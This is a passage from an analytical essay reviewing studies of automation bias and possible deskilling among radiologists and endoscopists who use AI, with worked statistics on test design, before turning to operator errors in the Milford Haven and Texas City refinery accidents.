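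The inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at choosing BI-RADS categories at a median of two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Given those beliefs, they had good reason to defer to the AI. Their mistake was trusting it too much, which ten correct suggestions in a row had encouraged them to do.

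The experiment didn't test radiologists without AI advice, so it can't show how much of the drop from about 80% to 20% was due to wrong advice. Right advice probably raised the first figure. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 55% of these mammograms correctly alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 35 points and right advice raised it by 25. If they would have rated only 35% correctly alone, wrong advice lowered it by 15. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) credits the experiment with strong internal validity because each radiologist saw both right and wrong suggestions. That is fair for comparing right with wrong advice, but a department deciding whether to use AI at all needs the comparison with no advice.

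Sánchez also warns against applying the percentages to practice, since 12 errors in 40 is a far higher rate than a deployed system would have, and no patient depended on the answers. But the gap is so large that it would be hard to explain unless the advice somewhat influenced even the most experienced group.

### Cancers that a real AI missed

Taib and colleagues, whose study supplied the catch rates in the missed-cancer formula, filled the main gap in that experiment by also having their readers work without AI. They also used a commercial AI, Lunit, and errors it actually made. The ten readers came from the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes, and six weeks later read the same 60 with Lunit. Lunit marked any region to which it gave a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100.

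The AI had correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers in the set and missed the other 14. It had also wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 healthy cases. The results for missed cancers and false alarms went in opposite directions.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so the median reader found ten alone and only five or six with the AI. On the 14 healthy women the AI wrongly flagged, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The median reader wrongly recalled 11 of these women alone and eight or nine with the AI.

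Strangely, false flags led to fewer false recalls. Taib's team suggests that readers may dismiss false flags, and an article by Hall concludes that radiologists' scepticism about AI flags is reasonably well calibrated. But readers still recalled most of these healthy women, so 39% is weak evidence of good calibration. AuntMinnie reproduces an example that suggests another possible explanation. On one normal mammogram, the AI displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. The readers may have taken the low scores to mean that little was wrong. If so, they deferred to the AI on both kinds of case, which happened to help when the woman was healthy.

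The eye tracking gives some support to the idea that readers search less when the AI marks nothing. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (brief pauses of the eyes on one spot) a second with AI and 0.47 without. On the falsely flagged cases, according to the study's abstract, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. The Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye tracking explained the mechanism behind the missed cancers, which seems too strong. In a reading of 25 seconds, the difference comes to less than one fixation, while the median reader lost four or five cancers out of 14. A rate for the whole case also cannot show whether readers looked at the cancer itself, so it cannot distinguish complacency, in which they never looked at it, from automation bias,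 in which they looked but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

### The fixed order and the small set of cases

Every reader in this study did the unaided round first. A reader who remembered a cancer from six weeks earlier would be more likely to find it with AI, which would work against the result. Readers may also have become less willing to recall women in the second round for reasons unrelated to the AI, which is more worrying. They would then find fewer cancers and wrongly recall fewer healthy women, which is the pattern Taib's team reported.

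If readers had become more cautious about recalling anyone, they should also have recalled fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly. The published summaries don't report whether they did. They do report that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which is evidence against a general change between rounds. Randomising the order, as the British CAD trial did, would have settled the question more directly.

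Fourteen missed cancers is also a very small sample. All ten readers saw the same 14, so two or three unusual ones could shift everyone's score in the same direction. Individual scores are even less reliable. A radiologist who catches 70% of an AI's misses overall would usually score anywhere from 7 to 13 out of 14 by chance alone. A department could use a set this size to look for a large effect across its staff, but not to pass or fail an individual.

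Enrichment is harder to judge because it could bias the result either way. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. Readers who noticed this might have trusted it less than they would a product that had been right for months, so the effect could be larger in everyday practice. These readers also had little experience of using AI, so their trust in it could grow.

On the other hand, people search differently when they expect to find cancer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading a cancer-enriched set without AI had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than those who had originally screened the same women. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, cites the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe on people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rarer. A reader who catches 71% of these cancers in a test might therefore catch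 fewer at work even without AI, which would leave less room for the AI's errors to lower the detection rate. The direction of Taib's result is more believable than its size, and Sánchez classes the result as a signal that needs confirming.

### False flags and small errors in the score

Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists in Munich look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries that can burst. Each radiologist read the same 20 scans in two sessions at least four weeks apart, using AI for half the scans in the first session and for the other half in the second. This kept a general change between sessions from being mistaken for an effect of the AI. On ten scans, the AI wrongly flagged at least one spot as an aneurysm,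 usually a loop or a normal widening of an artery.

The three inexperienced readers, all residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, rated the flagged spots "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Their recommendations for follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21 with AI. The three board-certified radiologists gave the "certainly not" rating 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The three neuroradiologists gave it 19 times in both cases.

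The same residents benefited most from the AI when it was right. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the fall was not statistically significant. A department that measured only sensitivity would have seen a large improvement and missed that the false flags misled these residents most.

Two of the radiologists said that possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted. A doctor in that position has noticed that the AI may be wrong and has not lost attention or skill, so teaching radiologists about automation bias would not remove the pressure. Many readers also assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly every aneurysm, and they worried little about misses. Kim's team tested only false positives, so we cannot tell from their results whether that confidence was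 safe.

The AI's errors were harder to spot in a simulation led by Pesapane. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps highlighting the areas behind its suggestions. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. When readers saw the AI's suggestion first, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they saw it after making their own decision, they changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%).

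The 34% figure is more informative because these radiologists recorded their answers before seeing the AI's, so it shows that they often gave up a correct answer they had reached independently. When readers see the AI's answer first, some who agree with its mistake might have made the same one alone, since neighbouring categories are easy to confuse.

Adding heatmaps roughly halved both rates. The least experienced pair followed wrong advice in 42% of AI-first readings and the most experienced pair in 30%, but two people per group are too few to tell much about the effect of experience in general. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the researchers say the rates are not estimates for real screening.

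### How AI can mislead radiologists and still raise accuracy

Other studies have found that radiologists do better with AI overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested 12 breast screening radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The area under the curve rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. The area is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy case, so readers ranked about 3 pairs in 100 wrongly with AI, instead of 7.

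The gain in recall decisions was less certain. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, with a p-value of 0.06, and specificity rose from 89.0% to 91.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With AI, readers looked at the cancers for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered less of the breast, 9.5% instead of 11.1%. This makes the search efficient when the AI marks the right place, but when it marks the wrong place or nothing, the cancer may be in the part they neglect. In AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Gommers says the benefit depends on the AI being accurate and warns against relying on it too much.

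The randomised trial of 105,934 women mentioned earlier gives stronger evidence of benefit. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. However, the trial compared two ways of organising screening, so these rates do not show how many of the AI's misses the radiologists caught.

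A simple sum shows how a harmful effect on AI misses can sit inside an overall gain:

sensitivity with AI = s × h + (1 − s) × c

As in the missed-cancer formula, s is the AI's sensitivity and c is the share of its misses that the radiologist catches. That formula assumed that radiologists accept every correct mark, so this one adds h, the share of correctly marked cancers that they recall.

Suppose the AI marks 90 of 100 cancers. Without seeing its marks, a radiologist would recall 85% of those 90 and 71% of the other ten, for a total of 83.6. With the marks, the radiologist recalls 93% of the 90 but only 39% of the other ten, for a total of 87.6. The 71% and 39% come from Taib's study, and the other starting figures are invented. The radiologist finds about seven more of the marked cancers but misses about three more of the unmarked ones, so the women harmed by the AI are not the ones it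 helps.

If the AI marks only 65% of cancers, as in Taib's test set, the same behaviour lowers the total from about 80 to 74. If it marks 90%, radiologists' detection rate for marked cancers needs to rise by only about 3.6 points to offset a 32-point fall in their detection rate for unmarked ones. The enriched set can therefore show a serious effect even though the same AI improves results in a screening programme, if it misses few cancers there.

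*The message matters* reviews several CAD experiments with similar results. Participants missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly, but when a mark failed to cover the cancer, they missed more than they did without the software. The average effect of CAD on misses therefore depends on how often the software fails.

### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

Radiologists can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice from AI. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls the rejection of AI advice algorithmic aversion and lists it alongside automation bias as a problem that can arise when humans work with AI.

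How much a radiologist should revise an estimate after the AI flags an X-ray depends on how informative the flag is. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and the AI flags it. If the AI flags 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, the flag multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4, which raises the probability to 69%. A radiologist who moves only to 30% has adjusted too little and ignored most of the information in the flag.

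That calculation assumes that the radiologist and the AI judge independently. If both reacted to the same pale patch at the base of the lung, the flag adds less information and 69% is too high. To weigh the flag correctly, radiologists would have to know how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own, which they can't tell from a mark on a screen. It is therefore unsurprising that they sometimes give the flag too much weight and sometimes too little.

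In the experiment by Dratsch's team, the inexperienced radiologists followed the AI's wrong suggestions most readily, but they also chose a different category in about a fifth of readings when its suggestion was right. They had a moderate-to-strong habit of agreeing with the AI but lacked a way to tell which suggestions were correct. Telling them to trust it less would have prevented some errors in the 12 cases where the AI was wrong and caused some in the 28 where it was right.

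Outside radiology, doctors can make less use of an AI's knowledge. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians with access scored lower than GPT-4 alone, but some may have dismissed correct answers or asked poor questions.

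The effect of AI assistance also varies between radiologists. An experiment by Yu and colleagues covered 140 radiologists and 15 conditions visible on chest X-rays. According to the summary in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026), some did meaningfully worse with AI than without it. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit.

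This seems to conflict with the studies in which experience gave some protection, perhaps partly because those studies had only five, three and two people in their most experienced groups. They also measured something narrower. A senior radiologist may resist a false flag better than a resident and still gain less from AI overall, because the resident has more to learn from its correct marks. A department therefore cannot assume that its senior staff are safe or that its junior staff are the problem. It has to test both groups with correct advice as well as wrong advice, because a radiologist who rejects everything the AI says would do well on a test made up only of AI errors.

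### Why a wrong-advice effect is not skill loss

Without help, the radiologists found a median of 71% of the cancers. Six weeks later, with the AI's output in front of them, the figure for the same cancers fell to 39%. They had used AI very little before, and one session is too short to lose years of skill, so the fall doesn't show that AI has made them worse at finding cancer. The experiment gives no reason to think their performance would stay down if someone switched the AI off.

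Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. A doctor who follows a colleague's incorrect advice has not necessarily lost the ability to diagnose, and the same is true of one who follows an AI's.

A test for skill loss needs two unaided readings, one before the person starts using AI and one after months or years of use. Taib's study had one unaided reading, at the start. A department that ran only this kind of test could miss skill loss. If a radiologist's unaided sensitivity fell from 71% to 50% over several years while aided sensitivity stayed at 39%, the gap would shrink from 32 points to 11, and the radiologist would appear less susceptible to the AI's errors.

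## Testing whether radiologists still read as well without AI

The fullest test for skill loss has radiologists read without AI three times: before they start using it, right after long use, and after several months of working without it.

Suppose a radiologist finds 85% of the cancers in a test set before starting to use AI, and 75% two years later on the first day without it. If the score is still 75% after three months of working without AI, the radiologist has lost a skill that ordinary practice does not restore. If the score is back at 85%, the radiologist may have lost the skill and quickly regained it, or may have had it all along and searched less thoroughly out of habit.

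Scoring the test requires a reference standard, a known right answer for each scan. Without one, it is unclear whether a radiologist who reports fewer nodules is missing real ones or raising fewer false alarms. The test set should also include healthy cases, which are needed to measure specificity. If sensitivity falls from 85% to 75% while specificity rises from 90% to 95%, the radiologist may only have become less willing to call something suspicious.

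The test also needs a comparison group of radiologists who read the same scans at the same times but did not use AI in between. Workloads rise and departments change what they consider worth reporting, with or without AI. If the AI users fall from 85% to 75% and the comparison group falls from 84% to 81%, AI can account for at most 7 points of the 10-point fall. Such a group is getting hard to find, since most British radiology departments already use AI. A hospital group that is still introducing AI could create a comparison group by choosing at random which departments get it first.

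### Three radiologists and 980 chest scans

Nobody seems to have run this test in full on radiologists. The closest attempt looked at lung nodules, small spots that are mostly harmless but sometimes early cancers. For *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) collected 980 chest CTs that three senior general radiologists had reported before any of them used AI for chest CT. The three then used nodule-detection AI routinely for about 26 months. They stopped using it for the study, and each reread their own old scans without it, then did so again after three months without the AI.

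| Reading | Scans reported as having a nodule | Share of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports, before AI | 370 | 37.8% |
| Reread without AI, after about 26 months of use | 260 | 26.5% |
| Reread after three months without AI | 423 | 43.2% |

The radiologists reported nodules on 110 fewer scans after long use of the AI, a fall of nearly a third. Three months later they reported them on 163 more. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of reporting a nodule were about 40% lower in the second reading than in the first (odds ratio 0.595, confidence interval 0.530 to 0.667). Nodules of 5 mm or less accounted for most of the difference. The confidence interval is narrow because there were many scans, but only three radiologists read them, so the result is weak evidence of how other radiologists would do.

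Wu and colleagues conclude that departments may be vulnerable for a time when their AI goes down, which would matter a good deal to anyone relying on radiologists to work unaided during an outage. But several other factors could explain these numbers.

The radiologists might have reported fewer nodules in the second reading even if they had never used the AI, because they had only the images. When they wrote the original reports in clinical work, they could presumably also see why a doctor had requested the scan and what earlier reports had found. A request that mentions a known nodule makes a 4 mm spot much easier to find. This difference can't explain the later rise, because they worked from the images alone both times.

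The rise is also hard to interpret because the radiologists were reading the same scans for the third time. They averaged over 300 scans each, so they probably did not remember many individual nodules, and anyone who remembered the second reading would be inclined to repeat its answers. More plausibly, they had worked out what the study was about and looked harder for small nodules. Wu and colleagues could have avoided this by using half the scans for the second reading and the other half for the third.

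The third figure is also suspiciously high. If the radiologists were only recovering a lost skill, they should have returned to about 38%, but they reached 43%. They may have become better than they were before AI, or they may have become more willing to call a doubtful speck a nodule. There is no way to tell which without a reference standard, and Wu and colleagues say that their findings reflect changes in reporting, not in sensitivity or specificity.

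Reporting more nodules can make radiologists less accurate. At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, the share of patients reported as having a lung nodule rose from 39.3% to 55.2% after the hospital introduced AI, according to *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (2025). Junior radiologists missed fewer nodules, but their false positive rate rose from 2.4% to 9.8% and their overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.8%, using senior radiologists' reports as the standard. So in the study by Wu's team, dropping the nodule from the report might have been a correction for some of the 110 scans.

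The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI caused the dip and rise. Three radiologists who had never used AI might have shown the same pattern if they had reread their own old scans twice.

### Lost skill or a changed way of searching

If the dip was real, and the radiologists did miss small nodules they would once have found, their quick recovery has two possible explanations. They may have lost some skill and regained it during three months of unaided reading, since people often relearn an old skill much faster than they first learned it. Or they may have kept the skill but got used to scrolling quickly through hundreds of slices, because they knew the software would mark every speck. That habit might last for a while after the software is removed.

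The size of the nodules suggests that the radiologists' habits changed, rather than their knowledge of what disease looks like. A radiologist needs patience to find a 4 mm nodule, but not much judgement to recognise it once it is in view. If long use of AI had damaged their knowledge, they would probably have had trouble with larger and more ambiguous findings too. This is only an inference, because Wu and colleagues did not measure how the radiologists searched.

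A department could separate the two explanations with two simple tests. On the first day without AI, it could show radiologists a small region of a scan and ask whether it contains a nodule. Radiologists who answer well but miss the same nodules in a full scan can still recognise them but are not searching well enough to find them. The department could also give radiologists a second set of scans and warn them that nobody else will check for small nodules. If detection recovers within the hour, three months of practice cannot explain the recovery.

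When a radiologist misses a nodule during an AI outage, the cause may be a habit of relying on the AI or a loss of skill. The effect on the patient is the same, but knowing the cause helps the department choose a remedy. A habit may need only a reminder and a slower worklist, whereas a lost skill needs retraining.

### A fall in detection in Poland

Colonoscopy provides the closest evidence from routine practice. A doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the AI marks possible growths on the video screen. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate is a better measure than the nodule rate in the CT study because laboratory examination of the tissue keeps false calls out of the count. But it does not show how many adenomas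 doctors miss. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced are also different people, so differences between the two groups can look like a change in the doctors' performance.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Sánchez searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found only this study.

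The 6-point fall is an observational result. It comes from comparing the months before AI with the months after, and nobody randomised patients between those periods. This is easy to miss because the four centres were taking part in a randomised trial, in which the date of the examination decided whether the AI was on or off once they had it.

The patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, because the centres could then take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025) that this increase in workload might explain the result. The workload may have risen less than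 those figures suggest, because the suspension also relieved the doctors of screening examinations, which the study did not count. The change in patients seems a more serious concern.

Some of the changes should have raised detection. Men, who have more adenomas, made up 38% of the earlier patients and 45% of the later ones. However, the later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection. Adjusting for sex and for whether the patient was over 60 barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. But more than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for their colonoscopy, so the adjustment could not fully account for differences in why they had one.

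In the later period, endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%) when using AI and in 22.4% of patients when working without it. Before AI was introduced, they had found adenomas in 28.4%. If using AI on some days had made the doctors careless on the others, we would expect detection on the AI days to hold steady or improve. Instead, detection fell in both groups, as it would if the later patients had fewer adenomas. However, the drop on AI days could be due to chance, because its confidence interval just includes no change.

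Budzyń and colleagues read these numbers differently. They suggest that trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefit, because the doctors in them also use AI on other patients and so do worse without it than they otherwise would. Whether or not that happened in Poland, the possibility is a good reason to recruit a comparison group from radiologists who don't use AI at all, rather than from those who have it switched off every other day.

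Budzyń and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the fall in detection, regression to the mean, which is the tendency of unusually high scorers to do less well the next time. Detection rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest. The five women among the 19 endoscopists dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men dropped only from 25.2% to 22.4%. Regression could well explain why the best performers lost most. It explains the overall fall less well, because detection should then have risen at the centres that started low, but it fell at all four.

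*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also summarises a published objection that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which critics find hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. The first part of the objection is weak, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the main result. The fall missed significance because the count varies so much from patient to patient. Advanced adenomas did stay level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but there were only about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, and the confidence interval is compatible with a fall of nearly half.

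Even if AI caused the whole fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues rely on this when they argue that no other trend over time is likely to have affected such experienced doctors. The same argument makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in effort, but they had no data on whether the doctors spent less time inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test the explanation.

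### No lasting fall in Japan and Norway

A Japanese centre looked for the same effect over a much longer period and did not find it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In colonoscopies without AI, endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand maintained their higher detection rate, and the weaker ones showed no significant change.

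As in Poland, the doctors went on using AI for other patients, so this result contradicts the Polish one fairly directly, though not decisively. Okumura and colleagues tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results are above or below a set rate. The total can keep climbing through a modest decline. If the set rate is 25%, for example, an endoscopist who slips from 35% to 30% still adds to the total with each batch of patients, only more slowly. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve with experience, which could hide a loss due to AI.

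*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, points out that endoscopists found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and over without AI than with it, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. That would be a harm of using AI rather than a loss of unaided skill. But invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small adenomas, so the doubling may mean that the patients examined without AI were sicker, despite the matching. If so, the detection rate without AI would overstate how well endoscopists perform unaided.

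*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, comes closest to the three-reading test. Thirteen endoscopists at three clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

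| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, and nobody got significantly better or worse after it was removed. The 36.3% in the last phase is weak evidence of a lasting gain, because the three of the seven doctors who had started with the lowest detection rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in that phase. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

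For the experienced group, which is the better match for the Polish doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At an odds ratio of 0.76, detection would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as in Poland. The trial found no sign of lasting harm but can't rule out a moderate one. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI while they had it, perhaps because they gave it little attention. If so, they developed little dependence that could have weakened their skills.

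Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results to timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. On this view, AI makes people search less well while they are used to having it, and the effect wears off. The CT study fits this explanation because it found a dip followed by a recovery. The Japanese results do not fit, because those doctors also worked with and without AI in the same period but showed no dip.

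The Norwegian trial would probably have missed a short dip in performance in any case. Its last phase pools examinations over several months, so a bad first two weeks would have little effect on the average. It also did not count polyps under 5 mm, and most of the unreported nodules in the CT study were that small. A trial that recorded the date and size of every finding after the AI was turned off could show both whether performance dips briefly and whether small findings are missed.

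### Readers who kept the AI

The Beijing study does not show whether radiologists' skill survives years of AI use. Besides comparing reports before and after AI, it covers three years of AI use at Anzhen Hospital, during which the share of nodules that junior radiologists missed fell from 7.1% to 4.1% and their accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.9%. But they had the AI throughout those three years. The figures could be the same even if their unaided ability had halved, as long as the software improved or they learned to use it better.

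The reference standard is also a problem, because *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* treats the senior radiologist's final report as correct, and the seniors could see the AI's output too. When the AI left a nodule unmarked and both doctors overlooked it, the junior's report counted as correct. The researchers also sampled about 200 patients a month instead of following particular radiologists, so the juniors in the third year may not have been the same people as in the first. The study is a reasonable test of how well a department performs with AI, but it doesn't test how well radiologists read without it.

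Interviews can at least show whether people who use AI every day feel they are losing skill. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with 42 radiation oncology staff at a North American hospital system as it adopted software that proposes radiation doses for cancer patients. The participants were doctors, physicists, administrators, and the dosimetrists who draw up treatment plans. Planning became 15% faster, but after a few months some participants began to worry, and one experienced specialist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting."

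These interviews are a good reason to test how well people can plan a treatment without the software, but they cannot replace such a test, and nobody ran one. Some of what the interviewees described was not loss of skill. One specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly, which is complacency, and another accepted suggestions without knowing the reason for them, which is deference. A person can do both and still be able to plan by hand. Ehsan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can lose skill to AI without noticing, so a department cannot safely assume that all is well because nobody complains.

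### How many cancers a test needs

Hospitals already audit their radiologists, so it is tempting to look for skill loss in the audit figures. The number of cancers makes this impractical. For two separate batches of cancers, the usual formula for the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the sensitivity before and p₂ the sensitivity after. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a change when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 85% to 75%:

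n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.01 = 247

The audit therefore needs about 250 cancers from before the change and another 250 from after it. If a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year and 7 in every 1,000 show cancer, that makes 35 cancers a year, so each batch would take about seven years to collect. A single year of results would reveal little, because a radiologist whose true sensitivity is 85% would usually find between 26 and 34 of the 35, depending on chance, and one whose sensitivity had dropped to 75% would often land in the same range.

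Ten such radiologists would see 350 cancers a year between them, enough to notice a fall in the department's average within a couple of years. But the average can stay level while some radiologists decline and others improve. The audit is also slow, since many missed cancers come to light only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. And in a department that uses AI every day, even a larger audit would measure how well radiologists read with AI, not without it.

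The formula also shows that a study must be large before a negative result is reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group were enough to detect a rise in polyp detection from 30% to 35%. The formula gives about 1,370, twice as many. Their experienced group did roughly 1,050 in each phase, which gave about a 70% chance of detecting a change of that size, and the inexperienced group did far fewer.

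A test set avoids the shortage because the department can fill it with biopsy-confirmed cancers. The department can also give the same cancers to the same radiologist before and after, which reduces the number needed. Only cancers whose result changes between the two readings help show whether sensitivity has declined. If 15% of the cancers go from found to missed and 5% go from missed to found, sensitivity has fallen by 10 percentage points, and about 155 cancers are enough to detect the decline. Adding an equal number of healthy cases brings the set to 310 mammograms. A radiologist could read them in a little over two hours at 25 seconds each, the median in the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues.

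Two years should be long enough for most readers to forget the cases. For the reading after a break of a few months, a second set of similar difficulty would be safer and would avoid repeating the problem with the CT study. Adding a comparison group makes the test larger still. If its members stay at 85% while the AI users fall to 75%, a study using separate batches of cancers needs about 450 readings of cancers per group in each period instead of 250, although several radiologists can share these readings.

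The unnaturally high share of cancers in a test set matters less here than it would for estimating how many cancers a department misses, because each radiologist's results are compared with their own from two years earlier under the same conditions. The department has to run the first test before it starts using AI. A department that already uses AI can only measure how well its radiologists read without it today and watch for any further decline.

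## What refinery accidents show about operators' ability to intervene

Nobody seems to have tested refinery operators before and after automation, as researchers have started to do with doctors. The closest evidence from real emergencies comes from accident investigators, who can often reconstruct minute by minute what the screens showed and what the operators did. In the best-documented cases, the operators were at their consoles and acted, but they misunderstood the state of the plant. Investigators attribute this mostly to false instrument readings, poor displays, thin staffing and lack of training. They give no clear example of operators losing a skill because automation had taken over the work.

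### A stuck valve at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven (the Pembroke refinery) in Wales. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lightning ignited vapours that had escaped from the safety valves of the crude distillation column. The disruption also caused fluctuations in the feed to the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. One of the unit's columns, the debutaniser, separates butane from heavier liquids.

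The debutaniser's outlet valve stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. For several hours, liquid flowed into the column but could not leave at the bottom. Pressure built up until a pipe in the flare system, which burns off waste gas, broke and released flammable hydrocarbons. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), compares this accident with the one at Texas City and notes that the readings for the valve's position, the liquid level and the flow out of the column were all inaccurate.

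Operators can detect this kind of blockage with a material balance:

liquid gained per hour = flow in − flow out

The control system did not calculate the balance between flow in and flow out, and its screens showed the unit only in separate sections. According to the CSB, the operators did not know how to calculate it themselves. Even if they had, a balance on the debutaniser alone might have misled them, because its outflow reading was wrong. Comparing the feed entering the whole unit with the products reaching storage would have been safer.

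Hundreds of alarms arrived in the last minutes before the explosion, and HSE says operators responded less effectively because there were too many. It also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A shutdown would have cut off the inflow even if nobody knew which valve had stuck. It is therefore more realistic to expect operators to shut a unit down than to find the fault, as long as they know in advance how long they may leave a discrepancy unexplained.

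Misleading instruments and alarm overload are the best-supported causes. HSE also names poor maintenance and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, both management failures. The operators lacked knowledge of material balances, but nothing suggests that they had ever had it. There is little evidence of complacency, because the readings they would have used to check the valve were also wrong.

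### Three hours of filling at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. The tower belonged to an isomerisation unit, which makes ingredients for petrol. They overfilled the tower, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

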